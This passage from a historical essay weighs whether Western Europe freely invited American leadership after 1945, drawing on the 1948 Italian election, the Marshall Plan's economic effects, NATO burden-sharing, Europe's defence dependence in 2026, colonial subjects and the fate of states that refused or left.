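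De Gasperi told Dunn on 5 May that nobody could govern Italy without the Communists. Three days later Marshall approved a plan to give a non-Communist government "all possible aid". On 12 May De Gasperi resigned, and by the end of the month he led a Christian Democratic minority government that depended on neo-Fascist votes in parliament. Washington endorsed the new government on 2 June.

It is hard to say who invited whom. De Gasperi and Washington both wanted the left out of government, and each was finding out what the other would do about it. De Gasperi was a willing partner, and any prime minister may change his coalition. But he had described the change as impossible, then made it within days of an American promise of support, so the promise was probably decisive for the timing and perhaps for the decision itself. Miller concludes that De Gasperi understood removing the left to be a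 condition of full American support. If so, Washington had already helped shape the Italian government that later asked for Marshall aid and joined NATO.

### The Italian election of April 1948

Italians could judge the change in the election of 18 April 1948. The Communists and Socialists ran together as the Popular Democratic Front. In January, Dunn warned that all signs pointed to a massive victory for the left, and in February the Front won local elections in Pescara. Communists seized power in Prague at almost the same time.

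American officials were quite frank among themselves that they hoped to keep Communists from gaining power legally in Italy. The CIA's *Consequences of Communist Accession to Power in Italy by Legal Means* (1948) dates from 5 February. A month later the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1948) reviewed NSC 1/3, a policy paper on the possibility of Communists joining the government "by legal means". Some officials feared an insurrection if the left lost, but their immediate concern was that Italians would vote for the left. Platt (1978) observes that American policymakers often viewed Italian politics in light of their own position towards the Soviet Union.

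Much of the campaign was public. On 15 March the State Department threatened to cut off all aid if the Communists won, and Marshall repeated the threat when the embassy reported that Italians were discounting it. The next day the Justice Department said it would refuse immigration visas to Communist Party members. This mattered in the south, where many families lived partly on money from relatives abroad. That day Truman also handed over twenty-nine merchant ships at a White House ceremony that an Italian crew filmed. The American, British and French governments then called for the disputed territory of Trieste to return to Italy. This forced Stalin to side with either the Italian Communists or Yugoslavia, and he sided with Yugoslavia.

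Private Americans joined in. Generoso Pope, a New York newspaper publisher, urged Italian-Americans to write to relatives in Italy and printed sample letters for them to copy. Hollywood supplied extra prints of *Ninotchka*, a comedy mocking Soviet life. By early April, about five million Italians a week were watching American documentaries and government films.

The rest of the American interference was secret. NSC 1/3 authorised the CIA to fund the Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats, a group that had left the Socialist Party in 1947 over its ties to the Communists. Truman overrode the objections of the CIA's lawyer and also approved covert arms shipments that broke American law. The American government sent $55,000 to the Christian Democrats through a Swiss bank, and officials arranged for American companies and unions to give secretly to the Social Democrats. Miller puts the total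 at millions of dollars.

Italians asked for much of this interference. Vatican officials urged the State Department to threaten to cut off aid. The Italian foreign ministry wanted more letters from America endorsing particular parties. When the Soviet Union protested about American warships, De Gasperi replied that they always came with his government's consent. But such invitations don't satisfy the authority condition. De Gasperi could ask for wheat on behalf of Italy, but he was a candidate in this election, and a candidate has no right to invite a foreign power to help defeat his opponents.

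The threats and the secret money raise different problems. A voter who chose the Christian Democrats because he wanted American grain knew what he was doing, and the United States did not owe Italy the grain. His vote was his own, but it mostly showed how badly he needed grain and should not be counted as support for American leadership. The secret funds were meant to change what voters heard without letting them know who was paying. One workable test of independence is whether the influence would still work if it were disclosed. The same test would serve equally well for persuasion by an AI system. American officials thought that much of their influence would fail if disclosed. They declined Frank Sinatra's offer to tour Italy because it was too heavy-handed, and Miller judges that discovery of the arms shipments would have been disastrous for De Gasperi's chances.

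### How far the campaign changed the result

The Christian Democrats rose from 36 per cent of the vote in 1946 to 48.5 per cent, on Miller's figures, and won an absolute majority in parliament. The Popular Front won 31 per cent. Some 26 million Italians cast valid votes, so about 2.3 million would have had to switch from the Christian Democrats to the Popular Front to put the Front ahead.

Miller does not think covert money was critical, since the Social Democrats also received a great deal of it and did badly. He credits the Christian Democratic victory to American economic aid and the promise of the Marshall Plan, to the Catholic Church, and to De Gasperi's skill in making communism the issue. The Church had pulpits, schools and a lay organisation, Catholic Action, that supplied the party with its local campaign workers. *Taking Off the Gloves* therefore mostly clears the CIA of having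 decided the election, but not the United States, since the aid and the threat to end it were also American. *The case for political warfare* (2006) gives the Italians more credit. It argues that Dunn helped to encourage a "perception of victory" in Washington, and that American strategists then overlooked the crucial part Italians had played.

The vote totals also suggest that the American campaign converted few people, unless large numbers of voters crossed in both directions. The Communists and Socialists together won about 40 per cent in 1946. In 1948, after the left had split, the Front won 31 per cent and the Social Democrats 7, for a total of 38. The Christian Democrats seem to have gained mainly from parties to their right, whose supporters were never likely to vote for Communists. The campaign may have done more to unite anti-Communists behind a single party, or to stop the left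 from growing during a hard winter.

That last possibility is hard to test because nobody can rerun the election without the threats. The polls of early 1948 predicted a victory for the left. If they were right, opinion moved a long way in about ten weeks, but the Communist coup in Prague, the Pope's appeals and the American campaign all fell within those weeks, so their effects are hard to separate. The National Security Council's *Draft Statement of U.S. Policy Toward Italy*, written in 1960, gives American aid and moral support only part of the credit for halting the Communists from 1948. The evidence supports about as much as that, and the council had no obvious reason to understate American influence.

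The United States might also not have let Italians choose the other side. NSC 1/3 recommended that if the Communists won, the United States should support Italians who were ready to make a last stand against them, even at the risk of civil war. In March, Kennan suggested that De Gasperi should ban the Communist Party. Hickerson rejected the idea because the democratic parties had a good chance of winning and civil war was not the aim of American policy. We do not know what Truman would have done if the Communists had won. But his officials were planning to resist the result of an election they expected to be legal, so the Christian Democrats' victory in 1948 does not show that Italy could have refused American leadership.

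The historian Paul Ginsborg, quoted by LSE (2018), called the whole intervention "breath-taking in its contempt" for the principle of leaving other countries' affairs alone. Miller argues that the campaign also did unintended harm by tying the United States to a conservative party that then neglected the reforms the Americans had wanted, and by leaving little room for a democratic alternative on the left. The National Security Council nevertheless considered the campaign a success and gave the CIA general permission for covert operations. In 1953, soon after her nomination as ambassador to Rome, Clare Boothe Luce declined to advise Italians on how to vote. "We don't like people or other nations to interfere in our elections", she told a reporter, according to a declassified history released by the National Security Archive.

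### Trade unions and German industry

American money also went to trade unions. In France a minority left the Communist-led General Confederation of Labour after the strikes of late 1947 and founded a rival, Force Ouvrière. The American Federation of Labor helped fund it through its representative in Europe, Irving Brown, and the CIA later contributed. French trade unionists had their own quarrel with the Communists, who had used the strikes to attack the Marshall Plan, so Brown was backing a split that already had support. Italy's unions also divided, with American encouragement. In both countries most organised workers stayed with the Communist-led federations, which suggests that American money could not buy their opinions.

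In Germany the Americans could block policies without having to persuade anyone. In December 1946 the voters of Hesse, in the American zone, approved a state constitution with an article that took mines, steelworks and power companies into public ownership. General Lucius Clay, the deputy military governor, had insisted on a separate vote on the article, apparently hoping it would fail. It passed with 72 per cent, and Clay then prevented the state from putting most of it into effect. In August 1948 the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, in the British zone, voted to socialise the state's coal mines. Britain's Labour government had just nationalised Britain's own mines, but it withheld approval under pressure from the Americans, who were by then paying most of the costs of both zones.

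Clay argued that such an important question should be left to a future government of all Germany. The argument had some merit, since one state's decision about coal affects every other state. But postponement favoured the side the Americans preferred. By the time West Germans elected a national parliament in August 1949, the shops had filled with goods after the currency reform and Marshall aid was arriving. The Christian Democrats, who by then opposed socialisation, won 31 per cent to the Social Democrats' 29, and parliament elected Konrad Adenauer chancellor by a single vote. It is impossible to say whether the Hessians' earlier decision would have lasted if the Americans had not overruled it.

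Ten months after the vote in Hesse, 63 per cent of people in the American zone told American pollsters that they trusted the United States. They may have cared less about public ownership than about food and protection. They may also have learned that their answers had little influence.

### The Greek request

On 3 March 1947 Greece sent the United States a formal written appeal for help, which American officials had drafted. Nine days later Truman announced the policy that became the Truman Doctrine. Apart from its authorship, this appeal from a government in danger looks like exactly the kind of invitation Lundestad had in mind.

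Britain had been supporting Greece in a civil war against Communist-led guerrillas. On 21 February it told the State Department that it would stop at the end of March. Loy Henderson, who ran the department's Near Eastern office, described what followed in an interview held by the Truman Library. His staff spent the weekend working out a plan. Congress would have to pay for it, so they drafted requests for aid on behalf of Greece and Turkey, in language that would help persuade Congress, and Henderson handed the drafts to the two embassies. The Greek reply came back almost at once and was "almost identical with our draft". The Turks changed theirs after several discussions in Ankara, but it still suited Henderson's purpose.

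As late as 27 February, Marshall told the embassy in Athens that nobody had yet informed the Greeks that Britain was leaving. Washington had therefore begun planning the aid before the Greek government, which was to ask for it, knew of Britain's departure.

The Greeks did want help, however, and would almost certainly have written their own request if somebody had asked them to. Henderson recalled that his office had already tried and failed to find a way to lend Greece money. The State Department recorded that the prime minister, Dimitrios Maximos, and the leader of the parliamentary opposition, Themistoklis Sofoulis, both welcomed Truman's announcement. In Athens, Time found people greeting one another with "Health to Truman".

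The Greek government might have written a narrower request. In the published note, reprinted in Papers Past's *Greece Turns to United States for Economic Aid*, Greece asked for American economic and technical experts as well as funds. The note followed the American draft so closely that this passage was probably American too. *Time* also reported that the Greek government liked the assistance but not the proposed supervision. The day after the request, Lincoln MacVeagh, the ambassador in Athens, advised in *The Ambassador in Greece (MacVeagh) to the Secretary of State* that American supervision should be broad and should begin by reorganising the civil service. Washington had drafted the appeal for money and, it seems, the opening for powers that the Greek government did not want to give. This casts doubt on how much Greece consented to, as well as on how independently it did so.

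MacVeagh also doubted that the Greek government had the authority to ask. He suggested telling congressional leaders in private that it did not represent the nation "under normal conditions", because Greeks had elected it in fear of communism at home and abroad. The Communists had boycotted that election in March 1946. In The Press' *U.S. Policy Towards Greece* (1947), Willard Thorp, an assistant secretary of state, says in public that the United States was underwriting the Greeks because it believed they were democratic. He added that they were free to take some other line, but that American responsibility would then end. Henry Villard, a State Department official, writes in *Memorandum by the Acting Director* that the Greek foreign minister, Konstantinos Tsaldaris, promised that summer to make no public statement in the United States except in accord with American wishes.

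### Large majorities and Soviet money

A defender of Lundestad can reply that majorities for the American connection were large and existed in places where nobody has found much interference, and that Moscow was also funding its allies. According to Soviet records used by the historians Elena Aga-Rossi and Victor Zaslavsky, Stalin agreed in December 1947 to give the Italian Communists $600,000 for their campaign.

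The first reply works for Britain, Norway and Denmark. American persuasion could have swayed perhaps a few per cent of voters there, and with a margin of ten to one the result would have been the same without it. But a large majority doesn't by itself show that interference made no difference, because a successful campaign might produce one too. We have to compare the margin with the number of votes the interference could plausibly have changed. In Italy, it is hard to believe that the covert money swayed 2.3 million people, but the threat to cut off food and fuel might have.

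Soviet money is relevant to whether the Americans were justified. If one side in an election has foreign funding, there is a case for helping the other side compete. American officials also sincerely believed that if the Communists won, Italy might never hold another free election, which was a reasonable fear after the Communist coup in Prague. But Stalin's payments to the losing side did not make Italian consent any more independent of Washington, just as a jury's verdict does not become its own because two companies bribed different jurors equally.

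Neither reply would help with the cases in which the Americans had the final say. In Hesse, Clay overruled the majority even though it was large and Moscow's money had not produced it.

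## What Western Europe gained and what it paid

Besides consent, Buchanan and Keohane's tests of an institution include whether it brings benefits that the alternatives would not. Economists have tried hardest to answer that question for the Marshall Plan, where they know at least how much money the United States provided.

### Marshall aid and the recovery

Marshall Plan aid was worth about 2.5 per cent of the recipients' combined national income in an average year. For some countries, the share was far higher. Alan Milward calculated the shares for the Plan's first year, July 1948 to June 1949.

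| Country | Aid as a share of national income (%) |
|---|---|
| Austria | 14.0 |
| Netherlands | 10.8 |
| France | 6.5 |
| Italy | 5.3 |
| West Germany | 2.9 |
| Britain | 2.4 |
| Sweden | 0.3 |

Aid was smaller in later years. Bianchi and Giorcelli (2023), in *Reconstruction Aid, Public Infrastructure, and Economic Development*, put Italy's five-year average at 2.3 per cent.

Milward argued against the Plan's importance. By the end of 1947, before any Marshall aid had arrived, industry in most of Western Europe was producing about as much as before the war, or more. Germany was the main exception, with output in the western zones at 34 per cent of its 1938 level that year. He also thought that without the aid most countries could have kept buying American machinery by importing less American food, though France and the Netherlands could not have. According to Crafts (2011), Milward concluded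 that the Plan had a small direct effect on growth. The effect on daily life might have been larger. France had cut its bread ration to 200 grams a day in 1947 and would have had to cut it further without American wheat.

The direct effect of the aid on growth was probably small. If the recipients invested all of it, and each dollar of new capital raised output by 20 cents a year, aid worth 2.5 per cent of income would add half a per cent to output for each year it lasted, or 2 per cent after four years. By comparison, West European output grew by roughly a third between 1947 and 1951.

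This arithmetic could miss much of the Plan's effect if shortages of particular goods were limiting production. A mill that has run out of cotton, for example, can't make cloth, however many looms it has. The German historians Knut Borchardt and Christoph Buchheim argued in 1991 that raw materials supplied under the Plan sped up the recovery of West German manufacturing by relieving such shortages. Ritschl takes the argument seriously but notes that these effects were probably temporary and may not have been large.

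The economists J. Bradford De Long and Barry Eichengreen agreed in 1993 that the Marshall Plan was too small to have worked mainly through investment, repairs or the relief of shortages. But they thought it had sped up growth considerably, because its conditions pushed governments towards stable money, freer prices and more open trade. They compared Western Europe with Argentina, which was rich in 1945, kept extensive controls on its economy and then fell behind. Eichengreen and Marc Uzan had earlier compared countries statistically and found that large recipients of aid recovered significantly faster than other industrial countries. Investment, imports and repairs explained little of the difference, which left policy as the most likely explanation.

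Aid can change policy without anyone giving orders. After the war, workers, employers and governments together claimed more than the economy produced, and prices rose as each tried to get its share. Any of them could have ended the inflation by accepting less, but each had reason to wait for the others to give in first. Foreign aid adds to what there is to share, so whoever gives in has to give up less.

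I find this more plausible as an account of France than of Italy.

The Italian budget minister, Luigi Einaudi, restricted credit in the autumn of 1947 and stopped inflation before the first Marshall shipment, though Italians already had reason to expect the aid. French inflation continued until the aid was flowing. Diplomatic records show that the United States repeatedly released money to governments that had not met its conditions. De Long and Eichengreen may be right that the Plan favoured market-minded politicians over their rivals, but this effect is much harder to measure than the amount of aid delivered.

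### Bombs and roads in Italy

The Marshall Plan's effects are hard to measure by comparing countries, because only about sixteen received aid and they differed in many other ways. Bianchi and Giorcelli instead compared provinces within Italy. They collected records of all 14,912 reconstruction projects that the Plan financed there and matched them with data on farms, firms and workers.

American officials might have given more money to provinces that were about to flourish anyway, so grants and growth could rise together even if the grants did nothing. To get around this, Bianchi and Giorcelli used the pattern of Allied bombing. Before Italy surrendered in September 1943, the Allies mostly bombed industry in rich and crowded areas. From 1944 they bombed roads, railways and German troops near the front, wherever the front was. Of 22 measures of a province's pre-war economy, only the number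 of tractors was correlated with heavier bombing in this later campaign. Heavily bombed provinces received more reconstruction money, so the bombing produced differences in grants that had little to do with a province's prospects. They estimated the effect of the grants from those differences alone.

The average province received $79 million in 2010 dollars. An extra $29 million raised its production of wheat and corn by about 22 per cent of the pre-war level. The estimates for grapes and wine are larger but much less certain. The study's headline gain of 10 to 20 per cent for major crops roughly matches the result of a different comparison, between provinces that differed by 1,681 tons of bombs. The extra $29 million also cut the number of farm workers by 23 per cent, while the number of tractors rose more than fivefold and industrial employment grew by 62 per cent of its pre-war level.

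Better transport seems to be the main reason. Peaches and asparagus, which spoil quickly, gained enormously, while walnuts and potatoes showed no clear change. Differences in wheat production appeared only in 1952, which counts against the idea that the bombing, or something else about the war, caused them.

However, the grants had this effect where bombing had made it sensible to build anew. The most heavily bombed fifth of provinces spent 80 per cent of their grants on new infrastructure, such as second railway tracks and wider roads. The least bombed fifth spent 2 per cent on it and used the rest to restore what had been there. The same money would probably have done less in a province with intact roads.

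The study also doesn't show how much richer the Plan made Italy. If farmers in one province won customers from farmers in another, the gap between the provinces would widen even if national output stayed the same. Some of the gains also faded, since the industrial gap between provinces peaked in 1971 and then shrank. The findings are therefore compatible with Milward's view of national growth. They fit less well with his claim that Europeans had nearly finished repairing their damaged capital before 1948, because according to Bianchi and Giorcelli, Italy had barely started on its roads and railways.

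The Italian government had little control over which projects went ahead. It drew up annual programmes jointly with the Americans, but the Economic Cooperation Administration, an American agency, then made the final decision on each project, including which roads to widen, without further Italian influence. Bianchi and Giorcelli regard this as a protection against local lobbying, which it may well have been.

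### The narrowing gap with the United States

On Lundestad's figures, which cover a longer period, West German output rose from 11 per cent of American output in 1950 to 19 per cent in 1975. That means West Germany's economy grew about 2.2 percentage points a year faster than America's, though the gap could be anything from 1.9 to 2.5 points because Lundestad rounded both figures. The gap per person was wider because the American population grew faster.

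These figures count against the view that the United States exploited its allies, because an exploited country does not usually spend a generation gaining on the country exploiting it. But they do not show that American leadership caused the growth, because West Germany had much catching up to do. Its engineers could copy methods American firms had already developed, and a new machine adds more to output where machines are scarce. Millions of people moved from farms to factories, where they produced more. Millions of refugees from further east, many of them skilled, also needed work.

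Countries outside the American system caught up too. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that between 1950 and 1973 output per person grew by about 5 per cent a year in West Germany and by more than 4 per cent in Finland, which took no Marshall aid and stayed out of NATO until 2023. Britain received more Marshall aid than any other country, but its output per person grew by only about 2.5 per cent a year, roughly the American rate. Britain had started much closer to the American level, so it had less to copy.

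American leadership could still have helped all of these countries. Finland sold timber and paper to West European customers whose prosperity may have owed something to the United States, and catching up is easier on a peaceful continent with open trade. Comparing European countries cannot reveal a benefit they all shared, but it does suggest that a country's growth depended more on how far behind it started than on how closely it was tied to the United States.

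### Who paid for defence

Military protection lasted much longer than the aid and may have been worth more. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Olson and Zeckhauser explained why the United States would pay more than its share of the cost, without assuming that Americans were generous or Europeans lazy.

Economists call deterrence a public good. If an American division in Germany deters a Soviet attack, it protects Belgium whether or not Belgium helps to pay, and protecting Belgium doesn't reduce the protection of the Netherlands. Olson and Zeckhauser imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. In the following version, which uses invented numbers, each division costs 11, and Little Atlantis values each one half as much as Big Atlantis does because it has half as much to defend.

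| Division | Worth to Big Atlantis | Worth to Little Atlantis | Worth to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 32 | 16 | 48 |
| 2nd | 28 | 14 | 42 |
| 3rd | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| 4th | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 5th | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 6th | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| 7th | 8 | 4 | 12 |

Without an alliance, Big Atlantis would buy six divisions and Little Atlantis three, since each stops when the next division is worth less to it than its cost of 11. Once they are allies, Big Atlantis still buys six. Those six now protect Little Atlantis too, and a seventh would be worth only 4 to it, so it disbands its army. It receives a third of the benefit and pays none of the cost. The alliance also has too few divisions, because a seventh would be worth 12 to the two countries together, more than it costs, but neither will buy it alone.

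Real alliances are less lopsided. A small state that saves money on defence becomes a little richer and may spend some of the saving on its own forces. In an all-out war it may spend as much as it can whatever its allies do, as Britain did between 1941 and 1944 while American strength grew. Armies also serve purposes unrelated to the alliance. Olson and Zeckhauser therefore conclude that allies who distrust one another may end up better armed, since each keeps forces for its own use.

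Olson and Zeckhauser tested their theory on the fourteen NATO members that had armed forces in 1964. The United States spent 9.0 per cent of its output on defence, Britain 7.0, West Germany 5.5, Denmark 3.3 and Luxembourg 1.7. The correlation between members' rankings by size of economy and by share of output spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. A correlation that strong would occur by chance less than one time in twenty.

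The finding depends heavily on which countries are included. Without the United States and Luxembourg, the largest and smallest members, the correlation falls to 0.19, so there was little relationship among the other members. Leaving out only Portugal raises it to 0.73. Portugal had the second-smallest economy and spent 7.7 per cent of its output on defence, but it was fighting to keep its African colonies, which had nothing to do with deterring the Soviet Union. American spending also paid for commitments in Asia.

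The United States produced 60 per cent of the fourteen countries' output and paid 71 per cent of their defence spending. The European members spent 5.8 per cent of their output on defence on average. If they would otherwise have spent as large a share as the Americans, the alliance saved them 3.2 per cent of output a year, more than Marshall aid had been worth and for much longer. This estimate is probably too high, since neutral Sweden spent only about 4 per cent. But NATO may have protected Sweden too. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that a country can be protected by an alliance without joining it if a member's territory lies between it and the enemy.

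They also thought that small allies had the stronger bargaining position. As with Marshall aid, an American threat to withhold help was hard to believe, because leaving Denmark undefended would have helped the Soviet Union.

### Germany and a hearing in Washington

The American presence also protected France and the Low Countries from Germany, which had invaded them all in 1940. They could accept a West German army in 1955 partly because American troops were stationed alongside it and an American general would command it in a war. West Germany had also promised not to make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. The promise helped West Germans too, since neighbours who no longer feared them were more willing to trade with them and let them govern themselves.

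American protection is hard to price, but going without it would have been expensive. France would have had to maintain enough forces to face both the Soviet Union and a rearmed Germany, or try to keep Germany poor, which would have hurt France's own recovery.

The alliance also gave European governments a hearing in Washington. In November 1950 Truman told reporters that the United States was actively considering using the atomic bomb in Korea. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington within days. Truman told him privately that he would not use the bomb without consulting Britain, but his advisers objected, and in the published statement he expressed only a desire to keep Attlee informed. Few other governments could have had that conversation, but Attlee still went home without a veto over a decision that might have led the Soviet Union to bomb London.

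West Germans faced this problem in its worst form. They had accepted nuclear protection that might deter a war, but they were unlikely to survive its use. In June 1955, a month after West Germany joined NATO, the alliance held an air exercise called Carte Blanche that simulated more than 300 atomic explosions, most of them on German soil. Press reports put the simulated German death toll at 1.7 million.

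### Military dependence in 2026

The savings on defence have turned into a cost now that the United States is withdrawing part of its protection. In the invented example, Little Atlantis paid nothing for the protection of six divisions, which were worth 66 to it. If Big Atlantis leaves, Little Atlantis can buy three divisions worth 42 to it at a cost of 33, so its net benefit falls from 66 to 9. It would also have to wait for them, because it disbanded its own army long ago.

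Europe's actual decline was less extreme. In 1964 its NATO members spent about two-thirds as large a share of output on defence as the United States did. By 2014 the figure was about two-fifths, and both sides' shares had fallen sharply. Elbridge Colby, the American under secretary of war for policy, blames the alliance's habits after the Cold War, when Europeans disarmed and relied too heavily on American money and forces. He wants Europeans to take over most of the continent's conventional defence, a policy he calls NATO 3.0. Taussig (2026), in *NATO 3.0*, supports higher European spending but thinks uncoordinated troop cuts, President Trump's occasional threats to leave the alliance and his claims on Greenland have damaged confidence in the United States.

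*Europe's Defense Dilemma* (Fix and Fiott, 2026) reports that in 2026 the United States reduced both its forces in Europe and the capabilities it would assign to NATO in a crisis, and that the Pentagon is reviewing what else to remove. In October the United States suspended its remaining aid to Ukraine, including intelligence that gave early warning of ballistic missiles. Ukraine was never a NATO member, but its experience shows how quickly Washington can withdraw a service that takes years to replace.

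Conventional forces look like the easier part. Brookings' *How can a 'Europeanized NATO' defend Europe with reduced American support?* (2026) judges that Europe is broadly on track to replace the conventional capabilities that the United States will withdraw. That judgement does not extend to everything the Americans provide. In May 2025 the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research organisation, estimated that replacing the whole American conventional contribution, including some 128,000 troops, would cost about $1 trillion over twenty-five years, of which $226–344 billion would go on buying equipment.

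Europe can afford such a sum, which averages $40 billion a year. European allies and Canada raised their defence spending by $139 billion in 2025 alone, according to NATO figures that Taussig cites, though that increase also has to pay for ammunition, repairs to neglected forces and much else. Time is a more serious constraint, because factories have long order books and crews need years of training. The allies aim to spend 5 per cent of output on defence and related needs by 2035.

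Command is harder to replace. Fix and Fiott report that European officers are taking over all three of NATO's joint force commands, which would run large operations. But Americans will lead the alliance's land, air and naval commands, and the supreme commander has been an American since 1951. That officer also commands American forces in Europe and connects NATO's nuclear planning with the American chain of command. A European successor would break that connection unless Europe and the United States devised another.

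Nuclear weapons are the hardest part. Britain and France have their own, and Fix and Fiott think Europe could deter Russia without matching its arsenal. But they conclude that European allies are not yet ready to take collective responsibility for nuclear deterrence. A Polish or Estonian government would have to believe that a French president would risk a nuclear attack on Paris to defend it, and more spending can't guarantee that.

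Fix and Fiott describe three possible replacements for the old arrangement. Europeans could run more of NATO while keeping the American nuclear guarantee, build a defence union within the European Union, or form a coalition of willing states that includes Ukraine. They expect some mixture, since none is a complete solution, and expect Europe's defences to look very different within a decade. If that is right, Europe could leave American protection, but only slowly, and the most dangerous years would come before the replacement is ready.

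It is debatable how much of this to blame on American leadership. European governments chose to spend the savings on other things, and their voters benefited for decades. But successive American administrations discouraged Europeans from building separate headquarters and duplicating American equipment, because they wanted NATO, and therefore the United States, to remain in charge. Olson and Zeckhauser's reasoning helps explain why Europeans took the risk. As long as the United States had so much to lose from a Soviet victory in Europe, its threats to leave were hard to believe. They became easier to believe once an American administration placed less value on Europe's defence, and allied spending has risen sharply since, though Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 would have raised it anyway.

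### People nobody asked

France, Britain, the Netherlands, Belgium and Portugal still ruled large empires when they invited the Americans to Europe. Their colonial subjects had no say in the invitations, and some suffered greatly as a result.

The war in Indochina is the clearest case. France had been fighting since 1946 to keep control of Vietnam against Ho Chi Minh's Communist-led independence movement. In May 1950 Dean Acheson announced that the United States would send military and economic aid, and by 1954 it was paying nearly 80 per cent of the war's cost. Washington wanted to stop communism in Asia, but it also needed France in Europe, where it wanted French agreement to West German rearmament. French governments argued that they could not fight in Vietnam and rebuild an army at home without help.

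Estimates of the dead in the First Indochina War run to several hundred thousand, most of them Vietnamese. France had started the war without American help and might have continued it for a while, so the United States is not responsible for all of those deaths. But France probably could not have fought until 1954 without American money. Keeping France content within the alliance therefore harmed people in Tonkin and Annam who gained nothing from the defence of the Rhine.

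American pressure helped end Dutch rule in Indonesia. The Netherlands was receiving Marshall aid while its army fought to recover the colony. When the Dutch launched a second major offensive in December 1948, the United States suspended the aid meant for Indonesia, and senators threatened to cut off the Netherlands as well. The Indonesian republic had crushed a Communist uprising shortly before the offensive, which made it much easier for Washington to take its side. The Dutch transferred sovereignty a year later, on terms that required Indonesia to take on 4.3 billion guilders of the colonial government's debt.

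The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 extended its guarantee to colonised territory in Algeria, which it called the Algerian departments of France, although most Algerians had no equal vote there. After the war of independence began in 1954, France took divisions it had assigned to NATO and moved them to Algeria. Portugal's war in Angola appears in Olson and Zeckhauser's figures as an unusually large contribution by a small ally, although from an Angolan point of view the same spending did harm.

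A smaller case involved the United States directly. In May 1953, a month before Greenland ceased to be a Danish colony, Danish authorities moved about 116 Inughuit, the indigenous people of north-west Greenland, from their homes to make room to expand the American air base at Thule. They had only days to leave and had to settle more than 100 kilometres to the north. Denmark's Supreme Court confirmed their right to compensation in 2003.

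These cases show the authority condition in its simplest form. The French government may have had the right to accept American protection for France, but it had no right to accept, on behalf of the Vietnamese, American guns to be used against them. Ho Chi Minh sent his own invitation in 1945 and 1946, when he wrote to Truman several times to ask for American support for Vietnamese independence, but Truman never replied.

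## What happened when European states refused or left

A government can benefit from an arrangement it had no power to refuse, so Western Europe's gains do not show whether it consented. We also need to know what happened to governments that refused. The Soviet Union is the obvious comparison, because it faced similar refusals at about the same time.

### Joining: Czechoslovakia and Sweden

On 7 July 1947 the Czechoslovak cabinet, led by the Communist prime minister Klement Gottwald, agreed unanimously to send a delegation to the Paris conference on Marshall's offer. Two days later Stalin received Gottwald and the foreign minister, Jan Masaryk, in Moscow. He told them that the conference was meant to isolate the Soviet Union and that he would regard attendance as an unfriendly act. The cabinet reversed its decision the next day. According to a friend, Masaryk said that he had gone to Moscow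 as the minister of a sovereign state and come back as a Soviet lackey.

Stalin didn't need an army in Czechoslovakia, which Soviet troops had left in late 1945, because the country relied on the Soviet Union for protection against Germany and the Communists were its largest party. The country lost its share of American aid and got several hundred thousand tons of Soviet grain instead. Within eight months it had also lost its elected government.

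Sweden attended the Paris conference on the Marshall Plan, took about $107 million in aid, and refused to join the North Atlantic Treaty. The refusal annoyed American diplomats and gave Sweden low priority for arms, but in 1952 the United States agreed to sell it military equipment. Neutrality was still expensive, because Sweden designed its own fighter aircraft and kept one of the largest air forces in Europe. It was also less complete than Swedish voters believed. In 1951 Sweden informally agreed, under American pressure, to restrict strategic exports to the Soviet bloc. A Swedish commission reported in 1994 that governments of the period had secretly prepared to receive Western help in a war.

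Iceland is a closer match for Czechoslovakia than Sweden is, because Sweden declined something from the friendly power, while Czechoslovakia wanted to accept something from the rival one. In 1952 Iceland extended its fishing limits, and British trawler owners responded by keeping Icelandic fish out of British ports. Iceland, a NATO member that hosted American troops, then sold the fish to the Soviet Union in exchange for oil and other goods. Within a few years the Soviet bloc was taking about a third of Iceland's exports. The Eisenhower administration was worried and looked for ways to offer Iceland better terms, but it did not order Iceland to stop.

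### Leaving: Hungary and France

A popular revolt began in Budapest on 23 October 1956. On 1 November the prime minister, Imre Nagy, announced that Hungary was leaving the Warsaw Pact and becoming neutral. Soviet forces attacked the capital three days later. About 2,500 Hungarians died in the fighting and some 200,000 fled the country. The government that Moscow installed executed more than two hundred people, including Nagy.

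The Soviet leaders decided to invade Hungary on 31 October, the day before Nagy announced that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, so his announcement could not have prompted the decision. Nagy made the announcement partly because fresh Soviet troops were already crossing the border. The Soviet leaders were reacting at least as much to the collapse of Communist rule as to the loss of an ally. In Poland that October, Władysław Gomułka had taken over the Communist Party against Soviet wishes, but he promised to keep the party in power and Poland in the Pact, and Moscow let him stay.

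De Gaulle wrote to President Johnson on 7 March 1966 that France would withdraw its forces from NATO's integrated command. He also gave allied troops and headquarters until April 1967 to leave France. Johnson told his officials not to quarrel with de Gaulle. The United States moved some 70,000 soldiers, civilian employees and family members, and NATO moved its headquarters to Belgium.

France lost influence over allied military planning and paid heavily for its own nuclear force. But it remained a party to the North Atlantic Treaty, so its allies still had to treat an attack on it as an attack on themselves. French and American generals soon agreed on how their forces would cooperate in a war. France returned to NATO's integrated military command in 2009.

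The two powers responded very differently, but de Gaulle was asking for much less than Nagy. He wasn't leaving the alliance or becoming neutral, and nobody expected him to bring Communists into government. A better test would have been a NATO member that tried to do all three, but none ever did. Portugal came closest, with Communists serving in its governments after the revolution of 1974. The allies restricted its access to nuclear secrets, and the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, considered isolating the country. In 1976 the United States, Britain, France and West Germany agreed to refuse Italy further loans if Communists joined its government. These were serious penalties, but neither country had to expect an invasion.

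Iceland nearly removed American troops in 1956. Its parliament called for them to leave in March, and the parties that supported this formed a government that summer. They dropped the demand before the end of the year, after the invasion of Hungary had changed Icelandic opinion and the United States had offered a loan. An ally could threaten to end the American presence and be offered money to reconsider, which suggests that it could withdraw its consent in practice. But the loan makes it less clear that Iceland let the troops stay because opinion had changed.

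### Imposed and invited empires

In *We Now Know* (1997), Gaddis took up Lundestad's phrase and contrasted an American empire that arose largely by invitation with a Soviet one that Stalin imposed. He traced the difference to each country's domestic politics. American leaders were used to bargaining and compromise, so they ran an alliance in much the same way. Stalin had governed by fear inside the Soviet Union and knew no other method. Gaddis also noted that East Europeans resisted when they could, while most West Europeans cooperated.

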